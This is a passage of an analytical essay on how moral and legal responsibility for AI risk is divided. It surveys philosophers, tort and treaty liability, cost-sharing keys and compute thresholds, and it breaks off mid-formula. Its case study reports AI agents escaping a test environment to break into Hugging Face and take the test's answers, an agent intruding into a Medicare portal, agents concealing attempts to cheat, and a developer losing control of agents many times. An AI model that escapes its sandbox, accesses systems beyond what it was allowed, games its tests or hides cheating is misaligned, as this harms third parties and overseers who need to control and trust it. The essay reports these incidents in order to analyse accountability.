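If the three directors vote on each condition and let those votes decide whether to release the model, the company will release it even though all three think it should not. Each can truthfully say that they thought the release was wrong. The company made the decision, and the directors are responsible for using a procedure that allowed it.

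In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, but the courts found no individual whose fault matched the scale of the harm. If nobody can blame the company either, such cases leave a gap in responsibility. List suggests that states should license powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they have procedures that make them fit to be responsible. He also warns against assuming that every harm leaves such a gap. If crowds meet by chance and a stampede follows, though no one was careless, no one is to blame. Frontier developers could not easily claim that an AI disaster was a freak accident, because their own leaders have published warnings about such a disaster.

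### Whether strangers can have a duty to organise

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a group can be blamed even if it has no way of making decisions. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, she imagined subway passengers who watch one person beat another and do nothing, though together they could easily stop it. Held thought we would blame the passengers for failing to act as a group. In a harder case, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and cannot agree on how to free him. No method of rescue is obviously right, but in Held's view the strangers are still responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one. The second case is closer to AI, where people who agree that there is a danger disagree about whether to pause, slow down or build better defences.

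Held considered every member of such a collection responsible, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, argues against this view by altering the subway case. The attacker is now too strong for any one passenger but not for two. One passenger calls the police and begs the others for help, but they all look away. Schmid concludes that the failure to act together is still attributable to all the passengers, but only those who refused to help are to blame for it.

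Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, restricts blame for a collective omission to people who could have helped, knowingly chose not to, and saw themselves as part of a possible joint effort. Suppose two people could have lifted a girder off an injured man. Any two people who were not there also failed to lift it, yet it would be absurd to blame them. Petersson allows that sanctions against a whole population might sometimes be useful, as strict liability is in law, but this would not show that anyone is guilty.

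With these limits, Held's argument applies to the heads of a few companies and the governments of the United States and China, who know about the danger and can contact one another within a day. It does not apply to most of the world's eight billion people, who know little about frontier AI and cannot organise its developers. Humanity has no way to decide collectively, but that does not excuse the people who could help to create one. Which body could properly speak for humanity is a separate political question.

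A developer that asks its rivals to slow down, gets no answer and goes on racing needs some further justification, because it is still adding to the danger it asked them to reduce. It may feel like the passenger who begged for help, but that passenger was not taking part in the beating.

### Whether a contribution can be wrong if it makes no difference

Most people who contribute to AI risk do much less than a company does. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tested whether a contribution can be too small to be wrong. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses one button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

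Parfit argues that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, and a thousand tiny harms add up to a large one. In another case, only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns of the switch would cause. He presses his button with the same slight effect. Many people think he does nothing wrong, though Parfit is inclined to disagree. Parfit therefore prefers an explanation that both sides can accept, that the harmless torturers act wrongly because each knowingly belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering.

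The word "knowingly" matters for accumulative AI risk. Someone who designs an app to hold people's attention may not know that other products are wearing down public trust at the same time. Once someone measures and publishes the combined effect, that designer is much more like one of Parfit's torturers.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an essay on climate change, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended people who contribute only slightly to a collective harm. He imagines driving a fuel-hungry car for pleasure on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He argues that global warming will happen with or without the drive, and that no flood or heatwave would be milder if he stayed at home. He considers a series of moral principles and finds none that clearly forbids the drive. He still thinks individuals should press their governments to act, because governments can make a difference.

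Shelly Kagan replied to arguments of this kind in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose that a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers kill, but every 25th triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who does not know which purchase will trigger the order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so buying a chicken causes one death on average.

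Parfit had made a similar point about engineers who ignore one-in-a-million risks. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, a catastrophe would occur about every ten days.

Critics of Kagan, including Mark Budolfson, object that real supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock and waste, which absorb small changes in demand. Suppose a farm normally sells 1,000 chickens a week and adjusts its output by 200 birds only if sales fall to 900 or rise to 1,100. A customer who knows that sales rarely fall outside 950 to 1,050 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a change in output. The expected effect of a purchase is then 200/10,000, or 0.02 of a chicken. Kagan's average is still correct across all possible levels of sales, but this customer knows roughly what the sales are.

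I think the critics are right that the calculation needs evidence about where the thresholds lie.

A small contribution can matter a great deal on average, but Kagan's arithmetic alone does not show that a particular contribution does if the contributor has good reason to think no threshold is near.

The same reasoning applies to a researcher considering whether to refuse to work on a dangerous model. Suppose the company would delay the model by a year if 200 of its 2,000 researchers refused. A researcher with no idea how many colleagues will refuse has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive, so refusing delays the model by a little over four hours on average. If the researcher knows that only a dozen colleagues share these doubts, the expected delay is close to zero. A promise to refuse if 199 others do the same would then make more sense. The researcher gives up almost nothing until enough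 people have joined, and colleagues learn that they would not be alone.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Developers can make the same kind of excuse by saying that another developer would have built the system anyway. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everybody. The first developer would be excused because of the second, the second because of the third, and so on until nobody is responsible.

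Thompson therefore changes the test for causing something. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act sufficient to produce it taken place. Suppose three developers each release a model that can help a terrorist make the same weapon. The terrorist would still have succeeded if any one developer had not released its model, but each release would have been necessary if the other two had not happened, so all three developers helped to make the attack possible.

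This answers the excuse as a defence against blame, but a developer deciding what to do next still has to ask what stopping would achieve. Parfit grants that a single act sometimes makes no difference. If a water cart for thirsty men is already full, an extra pint only overflows, and no one has a reason to add it. But a developer is rarely so easy to replace, because its rival may take another year to do the same work, and safety researchers could use that time. The excuse also assumes that the rival will race whatever others do, but in an assurance game the rival may be racing only because it expects everyone else to race.

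A better defence is that a careful company may reduce the danger by staying at the frontier if a careless one would otherwise take its place. This can be true, but almost every developer believes that it is the careful one, so outsiders need a way to check. The defence also does much less to justify overtaking careless rivals than keeping up with them.

### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that much of what people owe one another does not depend on who is to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes a liability model, under which responsibility falls on the person whose wrongful act caused a harm, and a social connection model, under which it falls on everyone whose actions help sustain a process with unjust results, even if they broke no rule. One of her main examples is people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. They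 are not to blame as the factory's owner is, but they share a duty to change the system, which they can fulfil only by working with others.

Young gives four grounds for deciding who should do more:

- **Power** over the process. In AI, the heads of frontier developers, the American and Chinese governments and the main chip makers have the most.
- **Privilege**, meaning that a person benefits from the process. Shareholders do, and so do users whose work has become easier.
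- **Interest** in changing it. People in countries without a frontier developer have a strong interest, because they bear the risk without controlling it.
- **Collective ability**, which belongs to people who can already act together, for example through a trade union, a university or a professional association.

Young gives duties even to the people at risk, because they often understand the harm best and reforms designed without them may fail. This may seem harsh, but Martha Nussbaum raised a more serious difficulty in her foreword to the book. Young wants to avoid blaming people for their part in unjust structures, but if someone ignores such a duty for years, it is hard to see why they should escape blame. Nussbaum seems right, and her correction makes Young's model more useful, because a busy executive would have little reason to act on a duty that nobody may ever criticise them for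 neglecting.

### How to divide responsibility for the direction of AI

Persson and Hedlund similarly ask how individuals, companies, governments and other organisations should divide the duty to steer the development of AI. They take five principles from the climate change debate and apply each to AI.

| Principle | Who would carry more responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Big companies, powerful governments, international organisations | A division that people find grossly unfair will not work |
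| Equality | Everyone equally, or groups that now have little say | Knowledge, money and power are unequal |
| Desert | Those who create the risks and possible benefits | They already have the most influence |
| Need | People most vulnerable to the effects of AI | They may lack the means to act |
| Ability | Those with knowledge, money or control | Influence becomes more concentrated |

Desert normally depends on what someone has already done. Persson and Hedlund extend it to future harm by counting who creates a risk, so a company can deserve a larger share of the duty before its product has harmed anyone. On need, they depart from a common view that poor and vulnerable people should have to do less about climate change. Cutting emissions is mostly a burden, but helping to steer AI also gives people a say in it, so excusing vulnerable groups from the duty could become a pretext for excluding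 them from the decisions.

Persson and Hedlund's central claim is that responsibility requires influence, because it makes little sense to tell people that they are responsible for something they have no say in. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but people can gain abilities. If fairness requires a group to take on more responsibility, others have a duty to help it get the knowledge and resources it needs. They conclude that effectiveness, desert and ability mostly favour giving responsibility to large organisations and influential individuals, while equality and need support dividing it more widely, including among people who now have little say.

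The argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to influence. Persson and Hedlund show that anyone who assigns a duty ought to grant the power to fulfil it, but companies and governments often fail to do what they ought to do. A developer could tell users to be responsible for how they use its model while giving them no say in what the company trains next. It would be safer to give people influence first, for instance through a vote or a right to information, and assign the duty afterwards.

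People who work on AI seem to accept that influence brings responsibility. Experts at companies, research institutions, parliaments and other organisations, interviewed for *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025), saw influence as an important basis for it. The interviews do not show that the experts are right, but it is notable that people with influence over AI endorsed a principle that gives them more responsibility.

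### What a researcher, a company, a government and a user owe

Researchers cannot escape blame by saying that someone else would have done the work. List argues that individuals are responsible for a group's conduct to the extent that they knowingly and voluntarily carry out its actions, authorise them or design the organisation. A researcher who trains a model carries out the company's decision, so one who knows of a serious danger and hides it is at fault. Before any harm occurs, researchers have fairly modest duties to report dangers, refuse work that seems reckless and find out whether colleagues would do the same. A researcher who resigns alone may achieve little and could leave the team less careful.

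A company owes more, because it controls the whole project and can be responsible even when no single employee is. Thompson wants organisations to appoint people in advance to look for structural faults and get them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the faults remain. These overseers must be independent and also know the organisation well. The two requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. Evaluators who work inside AI developers will face this conflict.

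Humanity lacks a means of making decisions collectively, and governments have the strongest duty to create one. The US and Chinese governments can impose binding rules on the frontier developers in their countries and negotiate with each other, and no company can do both. A state without a frontier developer has a weaker duty, though it can still join with others to demand a say. Governments should also be willing to name those at fault after a disaster. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson argues that this made its report less useful as a guide for future officials.

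An ordinary user has the weakest duty. A subscription of $20 a month comes to $240 a year, about one two-millionth of the cost of a $500 million training run, and the company would probably absorb the loss if one user cancelled. Sinnott-Armstrong advises his Sunday driver to press for better laws, and that advice suits users too, since they are in much the same position. Users who can do this through an organisation have more influence than they would alone, so they have a somewhat stronger duty to use it.

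## How duties and costs could be divided

A moral duty can be real and still too vague to enforce. Before a court can act, the law has to settle who owes the duty, to whom, and what happens if they neglect it. These questions are manageable when one company's system damages another's, but much harder when many companies have each made a disaster slightly more likely.

### The Hugging Face break-in

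In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The agents left the closed test environment and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried it out.

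Because OpenAI is known to be responsible for the intrusion, it had a duty to end the intrusion, give Hugging Face a full account and help with the damage. It joined the investigation, gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models for defence, and deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part. Hugging Face could also have sued for its losses, but it had not done so by the end of September, and its chief executive had thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

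OpenAI also owed a warning to anyone else its agents had reached. It found that they had entered four accounts at other services, and said it was notifying the owners. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct a separate case, in which OpenAI warned Australia late. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, but they did not email the Australian government until 10 September, and they used an address for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

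American regulators may have had no right to a report about the break-in at Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of that definition. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) has since reported a UN scientific panel's finding that agents had concealed attempts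 to cheat, which makes deception easier to argue, though the greater risk of catastrophe is still open to dispute.

Two lawsuits concern what OpenAI owed the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in September for an injunction forbidding OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST had to show that it was injured itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and others about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

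California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers the community. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

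Much will depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. LASST's hacking claim requires that OpenAI "knowingly" entered the servers or caused the entry, and staff who expected the agents to stay inside a closed environment did not intend an attack on a third party. But California alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before, that agents had already escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is true, OpenAI had reason to expect that agents could escape again.

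### Why a race has no such author

Suppose developer C cuts its safety testing from twelve weeks to four because developers A and B are about to release rival models. C's AI agents then shut down a power grid. C is responsible for the blackout. A and B made the shortened testing more likely, but they were only preparing products for sale, and C could have kept to twelve weeks.

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Under that test, neither A nor B would be liable, since either alone would have made C hurry. Much like Thompson, courts make exceptions for overlapping causes, such as when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed the house. Even then, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant acted wrongfully, and competing is lawful.

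A second difficulty is timing, because compensation normally requires a loss, and a race makes a disaster more likely long before anyone suffers one. Lawmakers can address this by making the creation of excessive risk a breach in itself, or by assigning costs under a fixed rule that does not depend on who caused what.

### Legal devices for shared harm

Lawyers faced similar problems in medicine, nuclear power and spaceflight before they arose in AI. The table lists the main legal devices and the conditions each depends on.

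| Device | Who pays | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Any wrongdoer may owe the whole sum, then reclaim shares from the others | Several parties at fault and one harm that nobody can divide |
| Market-share liability | Each maker, in proportion to its sales | Interchangeable products and known market shares |
| Channelled liability | One designated operator, whoever was at fault | An operator whom victims can easily identify, with insurance |
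| Strict state liability | The responsible state, without proof of fault | A cause that investigators can trace to a state |
| Due diligence | A state that failed to take reasonable care | A foreseeable risk and an agreed standard of care |

Joint liability suits harms caused by a few careless parties. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye, but nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could clear himself. Likewise, if agents from two careless developers wrecked a hospital's network at a cost of $10 million, the hospital could collect the full amount from either developer. This protects the hospital if one developer is bankrupt, but it also encourages claimants to pursue the richest defendant. Joint liability would not apply to A and B in the blackout case, because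 neither was careless.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours after her mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

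Suppose criminals use one of three downloadable AI models in an attack that does $100 million of damage, and nobody can tell which. If liability is divided by share of downloads, and the models have 50%, 30% and 20%, their developers would owe $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the third developer is beyond the court's reach, the victims would collect $80 million.

The comparison is imperfect because every company made DES to the same formula, whereas AI models differ. One model may refuse nine in ten criminal requests and another may refuse none, so equal numbers of downloads do not mean equal danger. A court could weight each developer's share by how its model performs in tests, but that would go well beyond *Sindell*.

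The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. The operator must carry insurance, and in exchange a state may cap the operator's liability. Victims know whom to sue and do not have to work out which contractor was at fault.

An AI system may have several plausible operators: the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the user who gave the instruction. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was all three. When a model's weights can be downloaded, the user may be impossible to trace or unable to pay, but making the developer pay for anything anyone does with its model could end open publication. Channelling liability to the developer works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor it and switch it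 off.

Under the 1972 space liability convention, a state that launches an object is liable for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia could claim against the United States for the Medicare intrusion without proving negligence, and the American government would have a financial reason to supervise its developers.

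Investigators can trace most satellites to a launching state far more easily than they can trace a copied model. The space convention also covers only injury, death and property damage, so an AI treaty would need to add harms such as stolen data. More encouragingly, the United States and China are now in much the same position with AI agents as the superpowers were with satellites. Both superpowers launched satellites and either could be hit by the other's, so each gained something from the rule that bound it.

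### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary international law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other states. This duty of due diligence binds them without a special treaty. A government breaches it by failing to regulate, assess or supervise a foreseeable danger, but has met it if it took proper care, even if an accident follows. This duty suits an AI race better than the other methods because each state answers for its own care and nobody has to decide whose developer would have won.

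In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change, in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. The judges unanimously rejected some governments' argument that no state could be responsible for a harm to which every state contributes. They held that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of any one state without pursuing all the others, and that scientists can estimate each state's contribution to past and present emissions. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

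The judges held that a state acts unlawfully when it fails to meet its obligations, including the obligation of care. They did not find that emitting greenhouse gases is unlawful in itself. They set a harder test for compensation, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the particular damage. A flooded island seeking compensation would have to prove that link in its own case.

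By the same reasoning, the American government could not excuse lax supervision of OpenAI by pointing to lax supervision in China, or the other way round. But the opinion is not binding, and AI is a harder case than climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while AI risk has no equivalent unit. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty for harm done through computer networks. The opinion is therefore more useful for establishing a duty to prevent an AI disaster than for deciding who should pay for one.

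### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Preventing harm costs money, and states differ enormously in their wealth and in how much risk they create. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities holds that all states share a duty but owe different amounts, depending on their means and how much they contribute to the problem. Governments adopted the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had already applied it by giving poorer countries more time to comply.

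The principle can fail if negotiators define the differences too rigidly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave emission targets only to a fixed list of mostly rich countries. China was not on the list, although its emissions were growing quickly, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The International Court of Justice, in its climate opinion, treated a state's position as changing over time. A fixed list of rich states would be even worse for AI. China calls itself a developing country but has several of the world's leading AI developers, so it would be exempt despite being one of the two states that matter most.

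A division of duties that ignored the differences between countries would not work, because a government with three AI specialists cannot be held to the same inspection duties as one with three hundred. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists unequal development, capacity and priorities among the obstacles to cooperation.

### Dividing a safety fund among three states

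Negotiators usually divide costs by a key, a formula that turns a measurable fact into shares. The three most common keys are contribution (who creates the risk), benefit (who profits from it) and ability (who can afford to pay). Suppose three states set up a fund of $1 billion a year for safety research and inspections. Norland has most of the data centres, Estmark has the most successful companies, and Sudria has most of the people.

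| | Norland | Estmark | Sudria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute a year (10²⁶ FLOP) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| AI revenue ($ billion) | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| National income ($ trillion) | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Population (million) | 50 | 100 | 1,100 |

Norland uses 12 of the 20 units of compute, so under a compute key it pays 60% of the fund, or $600 million. The same arithmetic gives the other payments, in millions of dollars:

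| Key | Norland | Estmark | Sudria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (compute) | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Benefit (revenue) | 250 | 550 | 200 |
| Ability (national income) | 150 | 300 | 550 |
| Equal mix of all three | 333 | 383 | 283 |

Each state pays the most under one cost-sharing key, and each can argue that another key is fair. If the keys were combined, the states would argue about the weights instead. With compute weighted at half and the other two at a quarter each, Norland overtakes Estmark, paying $400 million to Estmark's $363 million.

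The details of a key matter just as much as the choice of key. Sudria has the largest national income but only $10,000 a person, compared with $60,000 in Norland and Estmark. Greenhouse Development Rights, a 2008 proposal for sharing climate costs, accounts for such differences by exempting income below a basic level. If each person's first $8,000 is exempt, the income that counts is $2.2 trillion in Sudria, $2.6 trillion in Norland and $5.2 trillion in Estmark. Sudria's payment under the ability key then falls from $550 million to $220 million, going from the largest of the three to the smallest.

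The keys also create different incentives. If Norland halved its training compute, its share under the compute key would fall from 60% to 43%, so the key rewards restraint. But if its developers moved that half to data centres in Sudria instead, Norland's share would fall to 30% and nobody would be safer. The states would have to decide whether to count compute towards the country that hosts the chips or the country where the developer is based. The second option is better because moving a company's headquarters is harder than renting a data centre abroad. The compute key also doesn't reflect how careful developers are, so a reckless developer would cost its government as much as a cautious one using the same compute.

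The most defensible way to finance a fund meant to reduce risk seems to be to charge states mainly by compute and exempt those with low incomes per head. This puts most of the cost on states that can change what their developers do. Sudria would still have duties, such as reporting incidents and refusing to host developers who are avoiding the rules elsewhere.

### AI liability law in 2026

No treaty divides the cost of harm from AI, so claimants rely on national and state law. Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others.

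Computer-crime law is less clear, because lawmakers wrote it with human intruders in mind. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply to a company whose agent acted without instructions. They raise the same question about Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' systems during tests. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law. Parliament has not decided whether, or when, negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

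In most American injury claims, the claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult in a field with few settled safety standards. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying the stricter rule that courts use for activities such as blasting with explosives, under which whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The rule usually covers activities that few people engage in and that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Training a frontier model could plausibly qualify, but using a chatbot is too common to qualify.

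Product liability law is another way to assign the costs of harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. Two of the suit's ten counts are for product liability, and the state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If courts treat chatbots as products, claimants may be able to win by proving a defect, without proving negligence.

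The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Judges will be able to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments failed to agree. Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027.

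These laws improve a victim's chances against an identifiable company. None of them makes a developer pay for having hurried its rivals.

### Harms too large to compensate

Liability deters carelessness by making the careless party pay, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Spending $50 billion on a precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose money.

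One response is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for damage has reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices, so the developer pays part of the cost while it can still change its plans. But insurers can run out of money too. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant to carry cover of 120 billion yen, but compensation after the 2011 accident exceeded ten trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and the state had to step in.

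American nuclear law offers a model for dividing liability among competing AI developers. Each reactor operator buys its own insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant, all operators must contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give them a reason to object when a competitor cuts its testing to, say, four weeks. But it would be far too small to cover a $10 trillion disaster, and a developer expecting to win the whole market might accept the cost.

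The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed penalties for near misses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked harm it could not have compensated, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. In the example above, $9 trillion of the damage would go unpaid. If one such catastrophe follows for every thousand near misses, each near miss should cost the developer an extra $9 billion. If the ratio is one in a hundred thousand, the extra penalty should be $90 million. Nobody knows the ratio, so a court would have to guess within a very wide range.

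Weil's approach also needs someone willing to sue, and Hugging Face has shown that the obvious claimant may not. Public penalties would solve this, but the current ones may be small. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each counts as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counts every person whom OpenAI misled, and California also wants the company to give up profits from the practices.

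The prospect of a $9 billion penalty could discourage developers from looking for near misses, and they often hold the only evidence of them. Much of LASST's complaint draws on OpenAI's published technical report and on an independent report released the same day. A sensible scheme would charge a developer much less for a near miss it reports promptly and much more for one it hides. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports for the same reason. They also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company could otherwise avoid having to report risks by not looking for them.

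Penalties and insurance can make developers more careful about accidents they expect to survive. For a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or kill the claimants, lawmakers have to require precautions before training or release.

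## Measuring capability in order to set limits

Lawmakers who want precautions before training or release have to specify which models they mean, and so far they have mostly done so with a number. A crude number may be enough for a threshold, the value at which a duty such as reporting begins, because if it covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in some forms. A limit that developers agree not to pass needs a better measure, because a mistake either halts useful work or allows a model the limit was meant to prevent.

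A measure good enough for a limit would pass five tests:

1. It tracks danger, so that models with higher scores can generally do more harm.
2. Regulators can compare it across developers.
3. It is hard to manipulate, meaning that a developer cannot change the score without changing what the model can do.
4. Developers know it early enough to act, ideally before training and at the latest before anyone uses the model.
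5. Outsiders can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

A measure used to set limits should be available early and should track danger, but these requirements conflict. A number known before training cannot reflect anything that happens during training, and a full test of what a model can do has to wait until the model exists. By then the developer may be using the model, and thieves may be trying to steal it.

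### Training compute

Compute is the measure that lawmakers already use. The usual estimate for pretraining is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that the model reads. For each token the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* counts only the weights in use.

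An outsider who knows neither number can estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips actually achieved 20%, the estimate would be twice the true figure, which is tolerable when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

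The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the state laws that require incident reports, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1's training compute falls between the two thresholds.

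In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind his company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including models that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his statement and notes the problem it raises for American laws. California attaches some duties to any developer that has trained a frontier model, but others, such as publishing a report at release, apply only to the frontier models themselves. A Claude model that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore lead the field without being subject to the duties in the second group.

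Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would help for a while. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited a rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate still holds, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 10²⁵ in late 2028.

Some developers have moved much faster than that. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, without a giant cluster of chips, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, using about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half the compute of pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and got better perplexity scores than any publicly available open base model. Since GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, even the larger run used less than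 a fifth of the compute set by the European threshold.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no restriction on its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI, because experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, the compute used in one run is a poor measure of a model's capability, but a company's total compute is still a good indicator of how fast it can improve its models.

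Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from that total. They would restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, and they want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work so that it can continue, although counting everything a company does would be simplest. They would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. Experts will disagree about some projects, such as research on making a model follow instructions, which makes the model both safer and more useful for building its successor.

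### Loss, perplexity and the units

Efficient training defeats a compute threshold because compute is an input. Pretraining loss is closer to an output. For a text of *N* tokens it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

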